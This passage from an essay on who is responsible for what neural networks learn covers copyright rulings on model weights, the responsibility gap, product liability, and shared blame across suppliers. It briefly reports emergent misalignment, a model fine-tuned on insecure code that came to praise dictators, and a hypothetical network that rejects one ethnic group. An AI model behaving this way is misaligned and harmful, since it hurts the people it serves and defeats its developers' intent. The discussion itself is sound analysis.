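The judgment interprets only one exclusion in patent law. Calling a network a set of instructions doesn't mean that its developers understood or intended those instructions. But it does weaken the excuse that learned weights are separate from the program because no one typed them. A court in another area of law would still have to decide what follows from that.

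Copyright courts have had to consider what a model's weights contain. On 4 November 2025, the English High Court held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy, because they reflected learned patterns and did not store the training pictures. A week later, a regional court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, and that this counted as copying them. Simple prompts had produced the lyrics. The court held OpenAI responsible, rather than the users who wrote the prompts, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and was responsible for the models' architecture and for the memorisation. The facts and laws differed, so the rulings don't directly conflict. Only the Munich court cited the developer's training choices as a ground for responsibility.

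### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. On his view, it is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. Neither the makers nor the users of a learning machine can fully predict what it will learn, so some harms will occur for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

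Developers often cannot predict what a network will learn. Nobody specified the hospital detectors in the pneumonia networks, and emergent misalignment surprised experts. But people probably don't have to be able to predict a specific harm to be responsible for it. A driver who falls asleep cannot control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having driven while exhausted. Developers choose a training recipe knowing that it will produce representations nobody specified. They can then test the network, restrict its use or decide not to release it.

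This reply is strong enough to justify compensation. The law has long required manufacturers and the keepers of dangerous animals to pay for some harms they neither intended nor foresaw. The recitals of the Product Liability Directive apply this idea to AI by stating that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour. The manufacturer profits from the product and, unlike an injured patient, can spread the cost across all its customers.

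Blame requires more, because it implies that someone acted badly given what they could have known. Developers can be at fault for ignoring a known type of failure even if they don't know which representation will cause it. Since the pneumonia study appeared in 2018, anyone who pools X-rays from several hospitals has had good reason to test the network at another one, and a company that skips the test is to blame for the result. The researchers who first fine-tuned a model on insecure code had little reason to expect it to praise dictators. A company that did the same today and released the model without testing for this would have no such excuse.

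Neural networks can leave a gap in responsibility for intentional wrongs. If a network learns to reject people from one ethnic group and nobody wanted or noticed this, then nobody discriminated on purpose, and it would be unfair to punish someone as though they had. The victims can still win a case that depends on outcomes rather than intent, but they may not find out why they were rejected. A company can accept full responsibility for a refusal, apologise and pay compensation, and still be unable to tell the applicant what its network responded to.

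A more practical difficulty is that several organisations may each have made some of the choices. One company trains a base model, another fine-tunes it on data that a third company's model produced, and a bank decides which scores lead to a refusal. Each can say that another caused the problem. For injuries, the Product Liability Directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, and lets the injured person claim the full amount from any of those liable.

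Responsibility for other harms often falls on the organisation that took the decision, which may never have seen the weights or the training data. That is reasonable only up to a point. A hospital can't inspect a supplier's secret training recipe, but it can test the network on its own patients' X-rays before relying on it. It can also refuse to buy from a supplier that won't say which hospitals the training images came from.
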